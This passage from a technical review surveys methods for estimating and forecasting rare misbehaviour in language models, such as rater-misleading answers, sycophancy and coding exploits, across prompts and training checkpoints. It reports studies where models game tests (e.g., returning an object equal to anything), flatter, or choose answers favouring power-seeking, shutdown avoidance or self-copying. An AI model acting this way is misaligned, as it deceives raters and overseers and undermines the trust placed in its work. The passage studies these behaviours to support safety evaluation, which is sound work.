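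The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and its instructions described sycophancy as excessive agreement, praise and validation, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Angell and colleagues again drew 10,000 answers per prompt by direct sampling as a reference. They compared the average errors of importance sampling and direct sampling at several smaller sample sizes. Importance sampling was at least as accurate at every sample size for both models. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy than for invented facts, which both models produced much more often than sycophancy on a matching set of 20 prompts.

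This shows that steering can find a property that depends on the meaning of a whole answer, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are right. Angell and colleagues report error curves averaged over the 20 prompts, not the rate for each one, so a serious error on one or two prompts could go unnoticed. They also chose prompts likely to produce sycophancy, because on a typical harmless prompt it would have been too rare to check by direct sampling. Feedback training uses many such typical prompts.

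The experiment also measures something different from rater exploitation. Agreeing that a work schedule is outdated needn't mislead anyone, and the experiment did not test whether a rater would reward it. The estimator doesn't depend on this choice of behaviour, so a developer could instead count the answers that double judgement identifies as rater exploitation and build the steering vector from examples of them.

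A 20-fold saving would help most with expert judges, cutting the 1,900 hours of expert review estimated earlier for 10,000 answers to about 95. But importance sampling doesn't make the judge more reliable. It estimates how often the judge would flag the starting model's answers, including false flags. An ordinary answer can have a weight near 1, so one false flag among 1,000 answers can add about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate. People should therefore review the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

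### Training the proposal model's weights

Examples of a behaviour are hard to collect when it occurs once in a billion answers. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by training the proposal model directly. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adds a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the original model and trains it in repeated rounds. In each round, the current proposal model generates a batch of texts, and a differentiable *surrogate* (a score whose slope shows how each weight should change) is used to move the model towards producing the target event. A penalty on KL divergence at every token keeps the proposal model close to the original.

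When the penalty was too weak, the proposal model settled on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low. The model hardly produced the event at all when the penalty was too strong. The method therefore adjusts the penalty during training, strengthening it whenever the weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues caution that evenly distributed weights can't prove that the proposal model covers every way the event can happen.

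To check the accuracy of their estimates, they needed events with known probabilities. In most of their tests, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a continuation of "Once upon a time". To find its true probability, they added up the probability that the original model gave the token at each step of an ordinary continuation, stopping if the token appeared. Every continuation contributes something to this total, even if the token never appears, so about a million were enough to measure a probability of 1 in a billion to within about 1.3%.

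The full test covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). For 50-token continuations by GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used for training, the method needed only about 1/950 as much computation as direct sampling.

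Training takes a fixed amount of compute, so it saves compute overall only for very rare events. The next table gives results, at the same standard of accuracy, for 10-token continuations in which three words must appear in a fixed order.

| Words, in order | Probability | Direct samples needed | Samples needed after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
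| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |

A value below 1 means direct sampling takes less computation. For events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, training the proposal model took more computation than it saved. Importance sampling would not necessarily become more efficient if each verdict took more work, because the method as designed also uses a verdict on each of the 38,400 texts it samples during training.

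When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving in samples fell from about 2,090-fold to 196-fold, because the proposal model had to cover more ways of producing the event. There are many more ways to write a manipulative answer than to order three words.

### How much error remains

With only 128 samples after training, the estimates for GPT-2's rarest words could be wrong by a factor of about 15, even after excluding the worst 5%. The effect of such an error on a forecast depends on how the behaviour grows in training. Suppose a developer estimates a starting rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If log-odds grow at a constant rate, the predicted time for the behaviour to reach half of all answers is only 25% too long. Under the plain policy gradient, the predicted time is ten times the true time, and the developer might plan a short run believing it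 to be safe.

Mean squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy, can make poor estimates look good. Yang and colleagues report that the estimates for one word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion varied widely and were mostly too low, yet by this measure that word showed the largest apparent improvement over direct sampling. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, so a method that keeps missing the event can score well. Yang and colleagues instead measure errors in factors of ten and treat the error of a zero estimate as infinite.

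### What the training signal has to recognise

The surrogate for a single word is that word's log-probability, averaged over all positions. For profanity, Yang and colleagues used a classifier that adds up a fixed score for each token. They replaced the score of each sampled token with the average score of the tokens the model might have written there. This works because the classifier ignores word order and context.

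Manipulation has no such simple score. A developer could reward phrases that often appear in flattery, but this would miss misleading omissions, which depend on words that are absent. Yang and colleagues explain that a surrogate can safely give high scores to some innocent texts, because the judge will exclude them later and only a few samples are wasted. Giving low scores to some forms of the behaviour is more dangerous, because training may then leave those forms out. In a preliminary test that supports this, they trained a proposal model to write the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of other events. The error grew when other words also counted as the event, and when the event required further words.

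A score from a separate reward model would cover more kinds of manipulation, but the published method could not use it directly. A reward model scores a finished answer made of discrete tokens, so its score has no gradient with respect to the probabilities from which those tokens were sampled. A developer could instead reinforce whole answers that scored well. Ordinary feedback training already does this, so a later checkpoint of the feedback run could serve as the proposal model. Yang and colleagues tried a related approach, training on the highest-scoring texts, but it either barely increased the event's frequency or concentrated on texts already seen.

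They also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and tends to keep versions that score higher. With slightly more computation than Iterative Unalignment, it worked for the two most common of five words but never produced any of the other three, which had probabilities below 2 in a million. They did not run Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs examples of the event.

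Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without a proposal model. They pause at intervals to give more of the remaining samples to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event, and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. The staged count suggested earlier for multi-move manipulations relies on the same idea. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, in both small and large models. For rater exploitation, it would be difficult to recognise which unfinished answers are promising, because an answer that will leave out a drawback in its last paragraph may start exactly like an honest one.

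### Rarity over prompts

Another line of research treats the prompt as random and the model's answer to each prompt as fixed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a randomly generated input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers, and inputs such as random hexadecimal strings or strings of English words. For each kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion examples to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

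They compared importance sampling with what they call activation extrapolation. Their importance sampling methods use gradients to find inputs that favour the target token, then reweight them. Their main extrapolation method uses only ordinary inputs. It records the model's final internal activity on each one and splits the record into two parts. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

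Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat direct sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's output with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. Without them, a developer whose search found nothing would be left with an estimate of zero.

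Wu and Hilton think extrapolation could still be useful, because some events are impossible to find but have probabilities that are easy to estimate. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 apparently random bits. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is clearly about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

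Parulekar and Liu replace the independence assumption with a gradual search through the model's possible internal activity. They fit a distribution to the model's activity on ordinary inputs and draw points from that distribution. At each stage they discard the points furthest from producing the target token, copy the rest, and move the copies slightly. They estimate the token's probability by multiplying together the fractions of points that survive each stage. If half survive each time, 30 stages are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in a billion.

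When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method beat the earlier extrapolation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a training run is safe has reason to prefer overestimates. The accuracy of importance sampling depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the model's real activity.

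These methods address a different part of the starting rate from the one that Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues estimate. They apply when a manipulation appears on only one prompt in a million and the problem is to find that prompt. A developer usually has a list of the prompts for a training run, so it is more useful to know how often the model's varied answers to each prompt mislead the rater. Extrapolation from a single record of activity is also hard to extend to that question, because whether a token comes first depends on the model's activity at one moment, while a misleading claim can depend on hundreds of tokens. A probe could replace the judge, but the estimate would then measure how often the probe responds, which may differ from how often manipulation occurs.

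### What carries over to misled raters

| Method | What varies | What it needs to find the behaviour | Properties tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, steering | Answers to a given prompt | Examples of the behaviour | Harmfulness, sycophancy and invented facts, as judged by models |
| Yang and colleagues, trained weights | Answers to a given prompt | A differentiable signal that covers every form of the behaviour | Chosen words and a word-by-word profanity score |
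| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Prompts | The gradient of the target token's score | The model's top next token |
| Wu and Hilton, extrapolation | Prompts | Two parts of the activity that vary independently | The model's top next token |
| Parulekar and Liu, gradual search | Prompts | A score for how close the activity is to producing the token | The model's top next token |

Steering is the most promising of these methods for rater exploitation, because researchers have already used it to estimate a property that has to be judged from a text's meaning. It needs examples, but this is manageable when a developer can write them or instruct a model to produce them. However, flattery produced on instruction may differ from the flattery a model produces without it, and a proposal model built from the wrong kind would repeat the error in the worked example. Yang and colleagues have tested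 much rarer events, but only ones that a program can recognise from the words used.

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first, but they explain how to extend the method to conversations. The same simulated user replies to both models, so the user's probabilities cancel and the weight depends only on the assistant's turns. Those turns contain many more tokens than a single reply, so the weight is likely to vary more. Long written reasoning would cause the same problem, even if the judge read only the final answer.

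Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Wu and Hilton all treat the model as finished and ask how often it might fail in use. None of them trained the models on feedback after measuring them. Their results are therefore evidence about whether a developer can measure a small starting rate, but not about whether the measurement would improve a forecast.

Deng and colleagues' coding exploit would allow a direct test, because they have already measured its starting rates and onset times. The exploit begins with a recognisable line of code, so a surrogate for it would be easy to write. Researchers could estimate its rate on each problem from a few hundred weighted samples, enter those rates into SimHack, and see whether the predicted onset times are as accurate as those based on the full counts. Wen and colleagues' programming task would bring the test closer to the case of human raters.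 A computer can count the incorrect programs that earn reward in that task, so human reviewers would only have to check which of them mislead people.

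## Extrapolating from the largest observed probabilities and from early checkpoints

The methods so far estimate a rate for one model on prompts that a developer can test. Extrapolation uses patterns in those measurements to predict beyond them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate across prompts to forecast how a model will behave on the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. EleutherAI extrapolates across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to forecast which exploits the model will learn.

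### From ten risky prompts to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If users send many more prompts than the developer tested, some will probably have a higher elicitation probability than any tested prompt. The researchers aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the users' prompts.

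They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which is higher for riskier prompts. Let *S(ψ)* be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Among the riskiest prompts, they assume that

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores by least squares. For any *n*, the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

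The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw tends towards one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel partly by analogy with pretraining scaling laws, but mainly by how well it works.

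Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The model misleads the rater with probability 1 in 10,000 on the riskiest prompt and 1 in a million on the tenth riskiest. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line here passes through only these two points. The value of −log *p* is 13.8 for the tenth riskiest prompt and 9.2 for the riskiest, so it shrinks by a third when prompts become ten times rarer. Because the line is straight, −log *p* keeps shrinking by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer.

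| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one misleads the rater |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the top few measurements. If the riskiest tested prompt had a probability of 1 in 3,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 15, but if that probability were 1 in 30,000, the forecast would be 1 in 311. A line through ten points is steadier than one through two, but the highest score still has the most influence on its slope.

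### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two groups of behaviours. For misuse, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts about each. They measured how likely two Claude models and their pretrained versions were to produce a particular harmful sentence or a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give an assistant its role) and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the worse of two answers to questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

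They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked most of them on sets of up to 90,000, so the longest extrapolations cover almost three orders of magnitude. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log *p* log-normal and bases the extrapolation on typical prompts as well as risky ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

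| Quantity forecast | Fit to ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: probability on the riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful key word: share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one across all prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice: probability under the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice: share of system prompts that produce it | 1.05 | 4.1 |

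An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to think a model is safe. The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because those choices were already common. When no tested system prompt had made the worse answer more likely than the better one, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

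A developer can calculate the exact probability of a fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities, but a misleading answer can take countless forms, so its probability has to be estimated by sampling answers and judging them. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether a key word appeared anywhere. Their forecasts for a larger set of prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the larger set would contain nothing riskier than the tested one. However, 100 answers per prompt are too few to estimate rates far below 1 in 100 well.

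Angell and colleagues suggest filling this gap with their importance sampling estimates, and Parulekar and Liu propose a similar use for theirs. Angell and colleagues tested the idea on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They used estimates for a random 30% of the rewordings, the evaluation set, to forecast the chance that at least one of a number of unseen prompts would exceed a given level of risk. The forecasts were close to the observed values, but the test was easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the evaluation set contained another version of nearly every unseen prompt, and the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set.

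The method did worse on prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They trace such errors to three causes. With ten points, chance usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. A tail that isn't straight can make it too high or too low. If the evaluation set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt, the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues generated the misuse prompts for each substance by giving one set of instructions to one model, so the prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

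That third cause is a serious problem when forecasting rater exploitation. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 comes from a user who wants confirmation of a medical self-diagnosis, and the model is far more likely to mislead on these prompts than on any others. A training set of 20,000 prompts would contain about ten of these prompts, but a random sample of 500 has a 78% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores in that sample would then all come from other prompts, and they could still fall close to a straight line.

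### Whether training rollouts can replace deployment queries

A long training run, like a deployment, draws far more answers than anyone has judged beforehand. Early in training, while the model is still very close to the one the developer measured, it is reasonable to put the number of rollouts into Jones and colleagues' formula in place of the number of queries.

In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of 100,000 prompts would yield about 0.13 misleading answers in total if the model answered each prompt once. With 64 rollouts per prompt, they would yield about eight, with one expected from the single riskiest prompt. A developer could therefore forecast roughly when the behaviour will first appear in training and on which prompts. Repeating the same prompts gives the model more chances to produce the behaviour on each one but doesn't add any riskier prompts.

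The analogy between deployment and training fails once a rater approves a misleading answer and training reinforces it, because this changes the model that produces later answers. A deployed model is fixed, so one misleading answer doesn't change the probability of another. Suppose a behaviour starts at 1 in 10,000, the run draws 256 rollouts per step, and training adds 0.05 to the behaviour's log-odds at every step.

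| Steps completed | Expected examples if the model stays fixed | Expected examples as training reinforces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 73 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 5,900 |
| 300 | 7.7 | 29,500 |

The deployment forecast is nearly right for the first 20 steps but almost 4,000 times too low by step 300. It would stay right if the behaviour earned no more reward than its alternatives. It did stay roughly right in the control run described earlier, which had no planted tricks.

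The shape of the tail also changes during training. Schwarzer and Niekum make use of this by fine-tuning models so that the straight-line forecast becomes more accurate. In one experiment, users try to make a model reveal a password. The version of their training designed to change the model least moved it by only about 0.0005 nats of KL divergence, yet the highest probability of revealing the password on new prompts fell about 400-fold on average. If such a small update can lower the riskiest probabilities that much, feedback training might raise them without much visible change elsewhere. A line fitted to the starting model can't predict such a rise, because neither *a* nor *b* depends on the reward or the rest of the training recipe. Deng and colleagues deal with this problem by simulating the whole training run, and the rates on the riskiest prompts would be a useful input to that simulation.

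### Borrowing reasoning from a fine-tuned copy

EleutherAI researchers studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it on coding exploits and saved checkpoints along the way, at first only a few steps apart. They then tested whether the earliest checkpoints could be used to predict which exploits absent from the training examples the model would later use.

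To find exploits while they were still rare, the researchers made a second fine-tuned copy, the *donor*, and trained it on examples that paired coding problems with exploits and included no reasoning. When allowed to reason before answering, the donor still produced a working exploit about 34% of the time, usually after reasoning that showed an intention to fool the test. The researchers placed the opening words of this reasoning at the start of the subject's reasoning and let the subject continue. They weighted any exploit that followed as in ordinary importance sampling, with the donor as the proposal model.

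They left reasoning out of the donor's training so that its reasoning would still resemble the subject's. This worked better than the alternatives they tried. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor had a typical probability of about 1 in 7 million under the subject and led to an exploit 4.1% of the time. For openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were about 1 in 3 trillion and 0.5%.

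Even so, the estimated rates were badly wrong at first. The researchers checked them by sampling 64 answers per problem directly from the subject at the earlier checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

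At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion and the measured rate was 2.9 in 10,000, about 100,000 times higher. The measured rate is uncertain because it comes from two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but the lower end of its 95% interval, about 2 in 100,000, is still thousands of times the estimate. The estimates also fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. Two of the later estimates exceed 100%, which is possible for a weighted average but not for a probability.

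EleutherAI had explained that an accurate estimate would be valuable because a developer could conclude that a run was very unlikely to teach the exploit if the exploit rate were many orders of magnitude below one per run. At checkpoint 1, a developer who relied on the estimate would have expected about 0.0002 exploits in 59,000 rollouts, whereas the measured rate implies about 17.

### When the trend is better than the level

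The researchers then used only the slope of the estimates, not their size, to predict whether the rate of each type of exploit would ever exceed 10%. They found the slope by fitting a line to each type's estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number. The rate exceeded 10% in six of the 16 cases.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that emerged has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 with checkpoints up to about step 14. At the same cutoffs, openings from a fine-tuned model of another family scored 0.63 and 0.82, and openings written by Claude scored 0.27 and 0.52. Tracking the probability of example exploits directly, without any reasoning, did no better than chance.

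These poor estimates can still rank exploits correctly even though their bias was far from constant, so the slopes must have differed enough to be detectable despite heavy noise. A constant bias would not have affected the slopes. If the method missed 99.99% of the ways to reach an exploit at every checkpoint, its estimates would be 10,000 times too low, but their trend on a logarithmic scale would be unchanged.

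The experiment's design made large differences likely, because eight of the ten exploits that failed to emerge came from control models trained on other data. The prediction therefore mostly amounted to telling a model trained on exploits from one that was not. EleutherAI acknowledges this and calls the results inconclusive. Only two failures came from the exploit-trained model, and a random ranking would put both below the six successes one time in 28. The earlier AUC of 0.90 means that 6 of the 60 pairs of a success and a failure were in the wrong order, and all 6 could have been among the 12 pairs within the exploit-trained model.

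The study also used supervised fine-tuning because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* provides some evidence from real reinforcement learning, using a 14-billion-parameter coding model and tests it could cheat. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of wrong programs that pass the tests. They asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests would explain the result. The score was the share of programs for which the model's answers showed that it clearly understood all three.

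Among checkpoints at which the model cheated in less than 5% of its answers, those with high scores were followed by cheating in 37% of answers 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

A further experiment shows that a low rate of cheating can be misleading. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers switched to an accurate reward, and cheating fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the score hardly changed. When they restored the faulty tests, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The remaining 3% may have given the second run a head start, so the knowledge measured by the score may not explain all of the difference. Still, before starting a new round of feedback training, a developer should find out whether an earlier round rewarded the same exploit, even if the model now rarely uses it.

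A version of this test for raters would show the model a misleading answer and ask whether it was correct and whether a hurried reader would approve it. The score might be less informative in this version, because a model can learn from ordinary text that people enjoy flattery. It could therefore score high before feedback training even if it rarely flattered anyone.

### Most early exploits look accidental

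EleutherAI's early estimates were too low because the donor's openings steered the model towards deliberate exploits, while most of the exploits it actually produced contained no exploit-related reasoning. The openings also put such reasoning at the very start, where the model hardly ever put it. When a word such as "cheat" or "bypass" appeared at checkpoint 15, it typically came about three-quarters of the way through.

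Deliberate-looking exploits nevertheless grew faster than the rest. Their estimated rate, the measured exploit rate multiplied by the share of exploits that contained exploit words, rose 33-fold, from about 0.17% at checkpoint 15 to 5.5% at checkpoint 44. The rate for exploits of all kinds rose 15-fold. This difference may explain why the estimates' trend was informative even though their level was not.

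*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found a similar change during reinforcement learning. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended 82% of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended only 14% and acknowledged 74% as wrong. In one early example, the model returned an object that counts as equal to anything and explained that this ensured equality with the target.

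Misleading answers to raters could develop in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that two medicines are safe together and tells a patient so without hedging. The rater never comes up in its reasoning. If raters prefer the confident answer, training will make unhedged claims more common, including false ones. By the time considerations of what raters will accept appear in the model's reasoning, the behaviour may already be frequent, so a search for deliberate deception would find it too late.

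Finding no deceptive reasoning is also weak evidence that the model can't recognize ways to cheat undetected. When the same researchers questioned their coding model directly, it could often explain how a program would fool the tests, but about a third of this understanding never appeared in its written reasoning.

### What a false reassurance would look like

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to new prompts for a fixed model, so their method can miss changes in the model. EleutherAI extrapolates to later versions of the model using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed list of exploits, and can miss changes in either.

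A straight, low line through the ten highest prompt scores could falsely reassure a developer. The developer would calculate that even the riskiest of 100,000 prompts seldom produces an answer that misleads a rater. This could be true of the starting model, but it would become false after 100 training steps if raters had been approving the few misleading answers that appeared. The developer can check by measuring the same prompts again at an early checkpoint. If the highest scores have moved, the original forecast no longer applies.

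A flat trend across checkpoints could be falsely reassuring. The openings may lead to a form of the exploit that the model isn't learning, or the model may be learning an exploit not on the list. The checkpoints may also be too far apart. Wang and colleagues warn that someone who compares only the beginning and end of training can mistake the point at which a shortcut becomes obvious for the point at which it first emerges. They recommend searching coarsely through the checkpoints, then looking more closely at the ones where the shortcut becomes more common.

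A flat trend is particularly hard to interpret in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce its own examples of exploits. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning, every step gave the model exploits to imitate, so it could learn from the first 14 steps. In reinforcement learning with 256 rollouts per step and a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 70% chance that the first 14 steps contain no exploits. The trend would then be flat even if raters would have rewarded them. A developer should therefore record how many misleading answers raters have approved, and treat a flat trend as reassuring only after there have been enough for training to have had an effect.
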